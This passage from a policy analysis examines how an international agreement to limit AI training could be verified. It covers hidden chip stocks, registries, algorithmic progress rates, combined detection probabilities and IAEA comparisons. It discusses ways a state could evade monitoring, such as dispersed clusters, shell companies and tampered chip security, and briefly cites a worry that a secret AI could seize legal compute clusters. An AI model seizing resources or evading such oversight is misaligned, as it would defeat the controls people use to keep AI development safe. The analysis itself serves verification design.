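However, developers who can train wherever they like usually use a few large data centres, and Scher and Thiergart expect this to continue wherever no agreement restricts them. The main reason is that chips must repeatedly exchange and combine their results during training, which is usually slower between sites. Suppose a model has 100 billion settings of two bytes each, so a full exchange involves 200 gigabytes. This takes four seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, which is realistic inside a data centre. Over a one-gigabit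 internet connection it takes about 27 minutes, and the chips may spend much of that time waiting.

Researchers are finding ways to exchange less data, so this penalty is likely to shrink, but other costs will remain. At the price that Scher and colleagues give, 16 H100-equivalents cost about $500,000. Hiding 10,000 in groups of that size would require 625 sites and a little over $300 million, which a government could afford. Hiding 500,000 would require more than 31,000 sites and nearly $16 billion. Every site would also need rented space, electricity and replacements for broken parts. Small exempt clusters are therefore a more plausible hiding place for stocks near the bottom of MIRI's range than for stocks near the top.

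Negotiators could make the exemption harder to abuse by adding a memory limit to the limit on computing speed, because training a large model takes a lot of memory. An owner would have to register on reaching either limit. The few companies that make high-bandwidth memory could report their sales, which inspectors could use as a check. The combined rule would also cover some hardware that manufacturers don't sell for AI, but more ordinary businesses would have to register.

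States could also register every AI chip individually, including those whose owners are exempt from inspection, and record each sale. Officials could then notice when one buyer, or a group of related buyers, was collecting chips in many small lots. The number of entries is manageable. The United States alone registers more than 280 million motor vehicles, and 200 million H100-equivalents would be far fewer physical chips, because each newer chip is equivalent to several H100s. Chips would be harder to check than cars, though, because police can read number plates on the road, while a chip may never leave its room. The registry would record honest sales well, but officials would need other evidence to expose false ones.

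Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the outside connections of registered small clusters. In their example, 128 chips can communicate quickly with one another, but the outside connection is only fast enough to send text to users. The cluster can run models that are already trained but is of little use in a larger training run. They think the restriction would need physical access for inspectors and only minor changes to existing technology. It would not affect unregistered clusters.

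Small, dispersed sites are more likely to be discovered through people. Dispersal makes a secret project harder to see from space, but it requires more technicians, landlords and suppliers, any of whom might notice something odd. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably work well for checking claims about both chip production and AI development. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also lists whistleblower protection as a verification measure, so that employees can credibly confirm or deny what their employers report. However, a technician who maintains one small room may not know what it is for, and people in an authoritarian state may have little reason to trust a promise of protection.

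A tip is useful only if someone can follow it up. An agreement could allow *challenge inspections*, in which one state demands access at short notice to a site that another state hasn't declared. Inspectors could go directly to a building that a whistleblower had reported or that had an unusual electricity bill, instead of searching thousands of buildings. The notice would have to be short because a small cluster is much easier to move than a large data centre.

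### Chips in states that don't join

Chips outside the agreement may far outnumber the ones that members hide. If 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and, for example, 15% is in China, an agreement between the two would leave out the 10% in other countries. Under Plan A's projection for 2029, that 10% would be 20 million H100-equivalents, 40 times the stock of the secret project in its scenario. Finding nearly every chip in the United States and China would not reduce the number in other countries.

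These chips are easier to locate than a member's secret stock. Most of their owners have no reason to hide them, manufacturers have records of the sales, and satellites can photograph the larger sites. Many belong to American cloud companies with data centres abroad, and the US government could order those companies to register them. Monitors have no right to inspect the rest or to ask what they are being used for.

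Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the countries joining later would accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth they create. He considers their participation a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI. That is hard to reconcile with the registry's dependence on companies in other countries. TSMC is in Taiwan, ASML is in the Netherlands, and South Korean companies make much of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Alexander calls such places client states on very short leashes. If he is wrong about any of them, the count of new chips loses one of its main sources of information.

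Countries that only use chips have less influence. Members could refuse to sell them more. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make verification easier by concentrating computing power in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. MIRI would go further. It thinks leaders who feared extinction would demand monitoring from every country with significant AI infrastructure, and would threaten to destroy that infrastructure if a government refused. Such a threat might work against a small state, but it would be dangerous to make against one with nuclear weapons. A government that still refused would keep the chips it had already bought, and without new supplies its stock would shrink only as fast as those chips wore out.

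## What could a secret project do with the chips that are missed?

Under MIRI's proposed halt, monitors might miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the secret project in Plan A's scenario has about 500,000. How useful that many chips would be to a cheater depends on how large a model they could train and how fast better methods reduce the compute required for a dangerous model.

### From chips to training runs

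An H100 that achieves 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so one chip can do about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Ten thousand chips can do about 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP, and 500,000 can do about 6.3 × 10^27.

MIRI's halt would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, according to *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by AI Futures Project, the team behind Plan A. Figures for the largest recent runs are rough. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) puts frontier models in 2025 at 10 to 100 times the limit, or 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so 5 × 10^26 is a reasonable guess for a very large run in 2026.

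| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to 10^24 (MIRI's cap) | Time to 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | Time to 5 × 10^26 (guess for 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3 days | 58 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7 hours | 6 days | 5 months |
| 500,000 | 6.3 × 10^27 | 1.4 hours | 28 hours | 29 days |

These times assume that the whole stock works on a single run, with fast connections between the chips and no breakdowns. A real project would also need chips to test ideas and to use the finished model. If only a fifth of its capacity went to the main run, a project with 10,000 chips would take nearly ten months to match GPT-4's training and 20 years to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With 500,000 chips, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run would take only about five months.

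At the low end of MIRI's range, a secret project could therefore repeat work from 2023, and at the high end it could match the biggest developers of 2026. The high end is a plausible amount of hardware, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025.

Even the smallest of these projects would pass MIRI's cap within about two weeks. That would violate the agreement, but it wouldn't necessarily produce anything dangerous. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how much training would lead to dangerous capabilities, so they chose a low cap, which DeepSeek-R1 already exceeds.

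### When is the hidden stock too large?

If a secret project becomes dangerous at a fixed amount of compute, the danger depends on the number of hidden chips. Let R be the largest number of hidden chips that the other parties can tolerate, and S the world's total stock of chips. Monitors then have to cover at least a fraction 1 − R/S of all chips, which is also where the step occurs in the threshold argument.

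If R is 100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, monitors need 99.5% coverage when the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and 99.95% when it has 200 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put recent growth in AI computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate the stock would grow tenfold in less than two and a half years. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If monitors missed 5% of those chips, that would use up the whole allowance of 100,000.

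R also depends on how long the agreement has to last. If a dangerous model needs D FLOP and the parties want to be safe for T years, R = D / (1.26 × 10^22 × T). With D at 10^27, again only as an example, the parties could tolerate about 79,000 hidden chips for one year but only about 16,000 for five. A cheater probably wouldn't leave one job running for five years, because methods improve and a job started later could finish sooner.

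A government that mainly fears falling behind would instead look at the ratio between the hidden project's computing power and that of the monitored developers. Coverage of 99.5% leaves a hidden project with 0.5% of the world's chips, whether the total is 20 million or 200 million. In Plan A's scenario, about half of the 200 million chips are used for AI research, so a secret project with 500,000 chips has about one two-hundredth as many as the monitored developers use for research. Such a project could train powerful models and still be far behind those developers.

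Scher and colleagues use the fixed yardstick because they hold that anyone who builds superintelligence threatens everyone, so the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. The same yardstick suits the fear that a model will help terrorists make a biological weapon. A rival's better model removes that danger only if it provides a defence in time, and Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would always keep up. The ratio suits fears about military and economic power, where a weaker competitor is much less of a worry than an equal one. A government with both kinds of fear has to satisfy the stricter of the two, which will usually be the fixed yardstick when the chip stock is growing.

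The ratio is reassuring only while the monitored developers keep advancing. Under a halt, a hidden project only has to pass a fixed level, and every advance beyond that level adds to its lead. The AI Futures Project makes this point about a world that has shut down its chip industry. By 2040, a secret project with 100,000 chips might have improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 and be a few years from automating AI research, while negotiations over how to restart openly dragged on.

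Plan A has a milder version of the same problem. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when systems are roughly as capable as the most brilliant humans, and spend about ten years using those systems to work on safety. From then on, a hidden project would be trying to catch up with systems that were no longer advancing. The plan's defenders expect that lie detectors and better monitoring will have ruled out such a project by then, an argument that relies on detection rather than computing power.

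Comparing hidden chips with monitored ones also leaves out the possibility that a government openly breaks the agreement and uses its declared chips. Suppose a country has 40 million declared H100-equivalents and 500,000 hidden ones, and a dangerous model takes 10^29 FLOP to train. The hidden chips alone would need about 16 years. If the government perfected its methods in secret and then expelled the inspectors, its declared chips could finish the run in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of letting chips continue to exist under their own agreement, and they rely on enforcement to deal with it. One critic of Plan A worried that a secretly built AI could similarly work out how to take over a few percent of the huge legal clusters and then use an economy already full of robots. The critic thought a world with few chips would be safer, because a secret AI would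 have to build its own industry where others could see it.

### How fast does the gap close?

A project with too few chips today may have enough later without acquiring any more, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Suppose a dangerous model would take D FLOP with present methods, the hidden stock can do C in a year, and training becomes g times more efficient every year. After t years the model needs only D/g^t. That comes within the project's reach when it equals C, so

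t = ln(D/C) / ln(g).

If the danger level D is 10^29 FLOP, which is an assumption, a year of training on 500,000 chips would fall short of it by a factor of about 16, and a year on 10,000 chips by a factor of about 800. The times below don't include the year of training.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to close a 16-fold gap (500,000 chips) | Years to close an 800-fold gap (10,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|
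| 1.5× | 6.8 | 16.5 |
| 2.1× | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| 3× | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| 6× | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 16× | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Each halving of the hidden stock of chips delays the project by the same amount, ln(2)/ln(g) years, or about seven and a half months when g is 3× a year. Raising coverage from 98% to 99% halves the hidden stock and so adds the full seven and a half months, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds about a week. The last few percentage points are by far the most valuable, as the threshold argument implies, but any level of coverage causes some delay, and no level short of 100% removes the danger permanently.

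All of this depends on g, and estimates of g differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that nearly agree: a halving of required compute every eight months from Epoch AI, "maybe ~4x/year" from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and about 3× a year from a study of falling prices for open models. Scher and colleagues also use 3×, from research on models released up to 2023. They note that the minimum cluster size that monitors have to watch would shrink at the same rate. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

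Newer estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines estimates of models' capabilities with their training compute and release dates to get about 6× a year. But the figure ranges from 1× to 50× across three families of models. At 1× the 16-fold gap never closes, and at 50× it closes in under nine months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025, includes improvements made after the main training run, and finds 16× to 60×. The post's limitations probably push its figure up. Developers may have tuned later models to do well on the benchmarks, and later models are more likely to have been trained to reason step by step, which shifts some of the computing from training to use.

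Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the gain from better algorithms and data is several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that better data may account for most of the gain. A secret project could copy a leaked dataset as easily as a leaked algorithm, and rules that restrict research on algorithms would do little to stop improvements in data.

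The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, and this affects which one a verifier should use. A high catch-up rate describes how easily developers can reproduce what others have already achieved. A hidden project benefits from that rate if the monitored developers are ahead of it and their methods become known. Plan A would require frontier developers to publish their methods, so a secret project could read them too. After a worldwide halt, a secret project would have nobody to copy and would have to make its own discoveries. The lower estimates seem more appropriate in that case, although even they come from a period when thousands of researchers were sharing results.

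Chips also wear out. If a fifth of the hidden stock fails every year and the project can't replace it, an efficiency gain of g per year is worth only 0.8g. When efficiency improves 3× a year, this makes little difference, and the 16-fold gap takes 3.2 years to close instead of 2.5. At 1.5× a year, the time more than doubles, from 6.8 years to about 15. Below 1.25× a year, the hidden stock decays faster than methods improve, and the gap never closes. Wear therefore helps verifiers significantly only if something else has already slowed research.

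### Would a small project advance that fast?

The formula applies g to every project, but a hidden project has to find improvements itself or obtain them from others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect slower progress from a fixed stock of chips. It extrapolates a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year, and attributes 88% of it (measured in logarithms) to innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Most of that share came from replacing an older kind of network with the *transformer*, the design behind present-day language models, and from later finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Without the scale-dependent gains, the total improvement would be only about 2.6-fold.

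A hidden project could still get more than the 2.6, because even 10,000 chips can do training runs large enough to benefit from the transformer. But its cluster wouldn't grow. If much of the measured progress happened because companies kept building larger clusters, the project should expect a lower g than the historical record suggests.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, provides evidence on the other side. His study lists 36 innovations used in training two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the experiments in each original paper used. About half of the innovations would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the total compute OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight older chips. A single H100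 could repeat them in a little over a day.

The two findings are compatible, because an idea can take little compute to discover but help mainly in large runs. Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments, follow-up tests at larger scale and anything that companies kept secret. Compute requirements are also rising. Where the experiments used a significant amount of compute, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. That would hamper someone with 16 chips, but not a state with 10,000. A shortage of compute might also push researchers towards ideas that need less of it, which a secret project would find most useful.

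The AI Futures Project expects a secret project to be much slower than the table suggests, so it estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that winning a decisive advantage would take more than a decade. It thinks compute drives progress, including progress in algorithms, so a project with one two-hundredth of the monitored research capacity would make discoveries slowly. Plan A is also meant to keep algorithmic progress low for everyone. The legal developers improve their models mainly by adding chips, while the governments hold back better algorithms because these, unlike chips, spread to secret projects.

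As a rough check, the formula implies that a project with 500,000 chips would take ten years to reach a danger level of 10^29 FLOP if it gained only about 1.3× a year. For the same delay at 3× a year, the danger level would have to be almost 60,000 times the training compute the project could run in a year. The AI Futures Project's own model is more detailed, but it also depends on either a very high danger level or slow progress in hiding. Its picture of a project that gains a factor of 10 to 100 in the 2030s implies progress of only about 1.3× to 1.6× a year, which is below nearly all published estimates for the open industry. That rate may be right for an isolated group with a fixed stock of ageing chips, though no one has observed such a group. The margin may also be thin, because Plan A delays superintelligence until 2040 and a project that went into hiding around 2029 would have 11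 years.

Readers of the plan disputed the assumption about algorithms. One asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the methods everyone else had agreed not to use. The same reader put the computing power of a human brain at about one petaFLOP (10^15 operations) per second, roughly that of one H100, so a large hidden stock of chips might be enough to simulate a million minds if somebody knew how. Nobody knows how, and estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, but the comparison suggests that present algorithms are far from any physical limit. Others doubted that compulsory publication would discourage companies from making discoveries, since the first to use a new method still gains something. Another commenter wrote that a member of the Plan A team had conceded, on the commenter's own podcast, that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have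 to come from regulation.

AI systems that do AI research would change the calculation more than any of these points. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI improves the software that makes it better at research. If such a loop can accelerate without additional hardware, hardware limits stop mattering. In the formula, g would rise as the project advanced instead of staying constant. A verifier would then need to know when a hidden project could first run an AI researcher, because the rest of the gap might close within months. Forethought treats this as a possibility, and the evidence that many gains depend on scale counts against it.

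The starting date of an agreement matters because a state that begins a secret project with a copy of a model already capable of research doesn't need to train one. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to take effect before anyone has built systems that can substantially automate AI development, since such systems could find better algorithms that make up for a shortage of chips. Defenders of the plan also consider secret projects much more worrying if the agreement begins when AI is already speeding up its own development.

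### Could an agreement slow the research itself?

If chips alone can't keep g low, an agreement could try to restrict research. Scher and colleagues admit that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for doing it. First, steady progress makes the limits on chips obsolete. Second, sudden progress may do so without warning. The transformer alone brought a 7.2-fold saving, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. In the 16-fold example, one such discovery would reduce the gap to 2.2-fold, which ordinary progress of 3× a year would close in about nine months. Third, an approach quite different from today's might need far less computing.

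MIRI's proposed agreement would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes verification harder, but would exempt specialised systems such as those for self-driving cars. MIRI says it doesn't yet have a precise definition of the prohibited work. This is a serious gap, because inspectors have to be able to tell a forbidden experiment from a permitted one, and a better way to train a driving system could also be a better way to train a general one.

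Barnett's figures suggest that someone with a single legal machine could do much of the forbidden work, so the proposal relies on interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protection to detect it. Each side could also place permanent auditors inside companies that used to do frontier research, to confirm that those companies now only build products from existing models. American nuclear power plants already have resident government inspectors.

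The number of people to watch is small by the standards of intelligence agencies. MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and attendance at the main conferences at about 70,000, and thinks a few hundred people may be critical. One of its researchers gives a gut estimate that if the 500 most important people stopped, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its present rate. If the present rate is 3× a year, a third of that on a logarithmic scale is about 1.44× a year, and the 16-fold gap would take 7.6 years to close instead of 2.5. If a fifth of the hidden chips also failed every year, it would take more than 19 years. These estimates assume that people do the research. An AI system doing the research would have no colleagues to confide in and couldn't be called for an interview, and a state could run thousands of copies of it.

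A second check applies to training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which the agreement allows under supervision. Developers would submit their code, and inspectors would compare it with a list of approved methods. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. This would make it hard to test a new idea at that scale on monitored hardware. The check would not cover hidden hardware, and 10,000 hidden chips could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about 42 minutes. The list would be more effective against a company or a group of researchers without their own chips than against a government that had prepared.

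Plan A would regulate algorithms without banning research outright, but several of its readers doubted that officials could do even that. One imagined a regulator with 200 staff facing a foreign company that publishes a vague paper about a new dataset. Academics suspect the company's model has become smarter, but no benchmark shows it. Competitors copy the method before the regulator has arranged a meeting, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over an ambiguous measurement. This reader thought such a system could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and trusted governments far more to control factories and chips. If the rate of progress were halved, from 3× a year to about 1.7×, the 16-fold gap would close in five years.

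Another reader wanted much stricter rules, including security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading results, as governments already impose for nuclear weapons and some radar technology. The AI Futures Project replied that limiting what researchers may say to one another would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, though it was open to the idea if the political will existed. *Introducing Plan A* favors less burdensome measures that slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, because stopping it completely might require authoritarian methods or a general economic slowdown. It accepts that the agreement will therefore last only a limited time, and aims to finish the safety work within a few decades.

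## How much do several incomplete checks detect together?

The main reply to the threshold argument is that coverage is not the same as the probability of detection, because the other parties can also find a violation by methods that don't start from the hardware. An unregistered cluster still uses electricity, costs money and employs people who may talk. A secret project that needs several years to build something dangerous has to stay hidden for that whole time. The estimates of what it could do in those years assumed it would stay hidden because its chips were missing from the registry.

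In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues imagine a foolproof system that covers 80% of a country's computing hardware, and ask how much its rivals should worry about the other 20%. They think there is no short answer. Much depends on what else could expose a project in that 20%. If nothing could, the chance of detecting it is zero. If a rival's intelligence service has a 50% chance of finding it, the chance of detection is 50%, although coverage hasn't changed. Detection can also be unlikely when coverage is complete. Inspectors who may enter every data centre but visit only one in ten each year have 100% coverage of sites, but only a 10% chance each year of visiting the one being used to cheat.

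### The six layers

Baker and colleagues group verification methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully built, is supposed to do all of a verifier's jobs on its own, from checking declared work to ruling out hidden sites.

| Layer | What would give a violation away | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Signed records of a chip's work that contradict the declaration | A capable state may be able to tamper with the chip |
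| Network taps | Data passing between chips that the declared job would not produce | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | More power use than the declared jobs explain | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee who reports the violation | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Answers that contradict each other or the declaration | People may lie well |
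| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, hacked files or human sources | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The first layer requires chips that run only approved system software. This software would sign a record of every job, so a developer who falsely claimed to have trained a small model would have no record to support the claim. The chips could also stop working without a regularly renewed licence, which would make them useless at a hidden site.

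Taps and sensors are separate devices that inspectors could attach to existing chips. A tap logs a random sample of the data that chips exchange. Sensors measure power use, temperature and similar signs, which show roughly how much computing was done but not whether a declared job was real. The verifier would therefore also have to re-run samples of the job. To rule out hidden sites, inspectors would follow samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed.

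The other three layers depend on people. Published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4 (not counting Microsoft staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Different people would notice different violations. A researcher might see that a declaration misdescribes a model, a data centre manager might see unexplained jobs, and a builder or chip supplier might know about a hidden site.

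A government could watch its employees' phones and computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest that it regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office that the verifier guards. Everyone would stay for the same length of time so that an informer wouldn't stand out. Staff could also read their employer's declaration there and say whether it matches their work. Interviews might catch people who don't want to reveal anything but can't keep a false story consistent. Intelligence services don't need permission, and a country with a weak service could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

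Baker and colleagues treat financial audits, satellite images and suppliers' records as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. An auditor might notice that money is missing, or that an AI company claims to have spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations. Wasil and colleagues count electricity, customs and financial data among national technical means and list ways to evade each: putting the data centre inside a power plant, using older chips, or buying through shell companies. Harack and colleagues add that data on a country's power grid could reveal undeclared data centres, but governments may refuse to share them because the grid is a military target.

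Evading a supplementary check may expose the project to a stronger one. A state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, but few companies know how to do that, and their employees would become potential witnesses.

### Combining and repeating checks

Suppose several checks could each reveal the same violation, and each works or fails independently of the others. The violation escapes only if every check misses it. If the checks detect it with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance that at least one succeeds is

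P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If five independent checks each have a 30% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so together they detect it about 83% of the time. Harack and colleagues give an example with two better checks, which a cheater could evade with probabilities of 20% and 5%. The chance of evading both is 1%.

In the formula, the chance of detection rises with the number of checks because a cheater has to evade every one to stay hidden. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* contrasts this with ordinary computer security, where an attacker can fail many times and keep trying. Under a treaty, a single failure may expose the cheating.

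The same arithmetic applies to people. If each of 200 people on a secret project has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. Secret projects therefore have good reason to stay small, which AI systems that can replace engineers would make easier. Baker and colleagues expect automation to weaken the verification layers that rely on personnel, though they think some people would still have to build the data centres and give the orders.

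Repeating a check raises the chance of detection just as adding another check does. A 20% chance of detection each year becomes 67% over five years (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). Repetition helps less against shorter violations. A project that finishes in two years has only a 36% chance of being detected before then, and the other parties need some of those two years to respond.

### Inspecting a sample of sites

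Inspectors can't examine every declared site closely, so they would choose some at random. If V of N sites are in violation and inspectors visit n of them, the chance that they visit at least one violator is

P = 1 − C(N − V, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 1,000 sites, 20 violators and 100 visits, this gives 88%. Inspectors see only a tenth of the sites but have nearly a nine-in-ten chance of reaching a guilty one.

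That figure assumes that every violation seen is recognised. If only half are, the 88% drops to about 64%. Baker and colleagues also warn that small violations may be hard to tell from statistical noise with methods based on sampling and approximation.

Sampling is much weaker against a cheater who uses one site. Inspectors have a 10% chance of visiting that site in a given year, and drawing a new sample every year raises this to only 41% over five years. Reaching 90% would take 22 years, or 900 visits in a single year. A state that wants to cheat at declared sites should therefore concentrate the work in one place, although a large job there will be easier to recognise if inspectors come.

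Random inspections have no chance of detecting an undeclared site, however many visits inspectors make, because the site isn't on the list they choose from. Someone such as a whistleblower or an analyst with satellite images first has to add it. Random inspections and intelligence are therefore not interchangeable, even if someone assigns both the same percentage chance of detection.

### When checks fail together

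The 83% figure requires that all five checks can detect the same violation. Suppose that all five can detect unreported work at known sites, but only two can detect a hidden site. The chance of finding a hidden site is then 51%, and a careful cheater will build one. A sixth check on known sites would raise the chance of detecting unreported work there from 83% to 88%, but this cheater would be no more likely to get caught. If the sixth check could detect hidden sites instead, the 51% would rise to 66%.

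Baker and colleagues put a regime's overall chance of detection at about that of its weakest task, so extra checks help only if they improve detection on that task. A cheater could also commit a small violation of each kind, for example by combining a few thousand hidden chips with a few thousand chips' worth of unreported time at known sites. To address this, they propose setting the limit for each kind of violation at about half of what the parties could tolerate in total.

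Verification will probably be weakest at finding hidden sites in the first years of an agreement, because licensed chips and tracking from the factory do little about chips that a government bought and hid earlier. Only the three of the six layers that depend on people would help find those chips, along with supplements such as satellites and electricity data. If each of those three layers had a 30% chance of detecting the hidden chips, together they would have a 66% chance.

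Even that estimate may be too high, because the three layers share a weakness. A government could limit the project to a small, carefully selected and closely watched group, and that secrecy would defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and much of the intelligence work. Harack and colleagues point out that a government can keep a project's staff out of the whistleblower programme or threaten their families, and they assume that such programmes will not work for secret state projects. Interviews would face much the same problem. If only intelligence remained, the 66% would fall to 30%. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, but they call the effectiveness of all three layers unclear.

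Suppose there is a 30% chance that the cheater can exploit a single flaw that disables all five checks in the earlier calculation. The chance of detection is zero if that happens and 83% otherwise, so the overall chance is 0.7 × 83%, or 58%. Ten checks with the same flaw would raise it only to 68%, and no number of them could raise it above 70%. Halving the chance of the flaw to 15% would give 71% with the original five checks. Buying monitoring equipment from a second supplier might therefore improve detection more than installing twice as much.

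Repeated checks can fail together too. A 20% average chance of detection per year might mean that half of all secret projects are careless, with a 40% chance of discovery each year, while the other half are hidden too well ever to be found. The chance of detection over five years is then 46%, rather than the 67% it would be if each year's check were independent. Most careless projects would be found early, so a project that had survived five years would almost certainly be well hidden, and the sixth year's check would have only about a 3% chance of finding it.

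Evading one layer can also make another more likely to detect the violation. A state that wanted to put a flaw into a chip's security features would need people to design it and get it through the factory. One interviewee with chip-manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Defeating a technical check this way would then give the whistleblower programme more potential informants. The simple formula leaves out this effect, so it understates the layers' combined chance of detection where the effect is strong.

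### False alarms

Every check will sometimes flag an innocent party, so adding checks increases false alarms as well as detections. If five independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of honest sites, about 23% of honest sites will be flagged by at least one check.

Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 sites, of which ten are in violation, and each check has the usual 30% chance of catching a violator. The verifier could act on any alarm, act only when two checks raise an alarm, or follow the first alarm with a closer inspection before acting. In the table, the closer inspection confirms 90% of real violations and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms.

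| Rule | Violators identified (of 10) | Honest sites accused (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one alarm | 8.3 | 224 |
| At least two alarms | 4.7 | 22 |
| Any one alarm, then a closer look | 7.5 | 2 |

Under the first rule, about 96% of accusations would be false, and governments would soon stop taking them seriously. Waiting for a second alarm prevents most false accusations but misses more than half the violators. Follow-up still catches most of the violators detected under the first rule and removes nearly all the false accusations. It requires about 230 closer examinations, nearly all of them at compliant sites whose owners may object.

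Baker and colleagues suggest escalating in steps. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, as in some arms control treaties. If the answer didn't settle the matter, the verifier could take more samples at the suspicious site, interview more staff or direct satellites at it. Next it could ask for more intrusive access, and eventually have its own people read the developer's code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some chips during the investigation. The parties could also impose part of a penalty when evidence is ambiguous, so that a cheater couldn't escape punishment by splitting one large violation into many small, doubtful ones.

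A shutdown would stop work on declared chips but not on hidden ones. The steps before a shutdown also take time, which a violator can use. If a forbidden training run takes three months and the verifier needs two months to resolve an alarm, the verifier has to raise the alarm within the first month to stop the run before it finishes.

The procedure also has to distinguish cheating from malfunction. A record may fail to match because somebody altered it, because the software misjudged an unusual case, or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit. *A system overview* warns that false accusations will destroy the agreement if the parties treat every mismatch as cheating, and that detection becomes much less useful if a cheater can blame every mismatch on faulty equipment. The draft therefore proposes that the parties test the system for typical errors beforehand and agree on an investigation that always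 attributes the problem to either cheating or malfunction.

### How nuclear inspectors decide what is enough

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It plans its inspections to detect the diversion of a given quantity of material, within a given time and with a given probability, rather than to account for every gram.

The quantity, called a *significant quantity*, is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The deadline depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The usual goal is to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched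 uranium.

The target detection probability determines how many items inspectors measure. The IAEA has used 90% as a high target and 20% as a low one, and it usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. So a respected verification body openly accepts some chance of missing a diversion. However, these targets apply only to material that inspectors know about, and Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 showed how much a state could do without their knowledge.

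Measurement error limits what the IAEA can promise even at declared sites. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, up to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could be missing without a clear discrepancy. Inspectors at such plants therefore have to supplement the bookkeeping with cameras, seals and close observation of the process.

AI chips have no threshold equivalent to the 8 kg. Baker and colleagues decline to set a precise one because a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time. A threshold for AI would therefore have to combine the number of chips with how long they run. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 79 chip-years, or 79 H100s running for a year or about 950 running for a month.

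The deadline then determines how small a cluster the verifier has to find. If it can detect a hidden cluster within a month, it can ignore any with fewer than about 950 chips. If it needs a year, it has to find clusters as small as 79 chips. With a danger level of 10²⁷ FLOP, the figures are about 950,000 and 79,000 chips. The parties would also need time to respond, so detection would have to come well before the end of the run.

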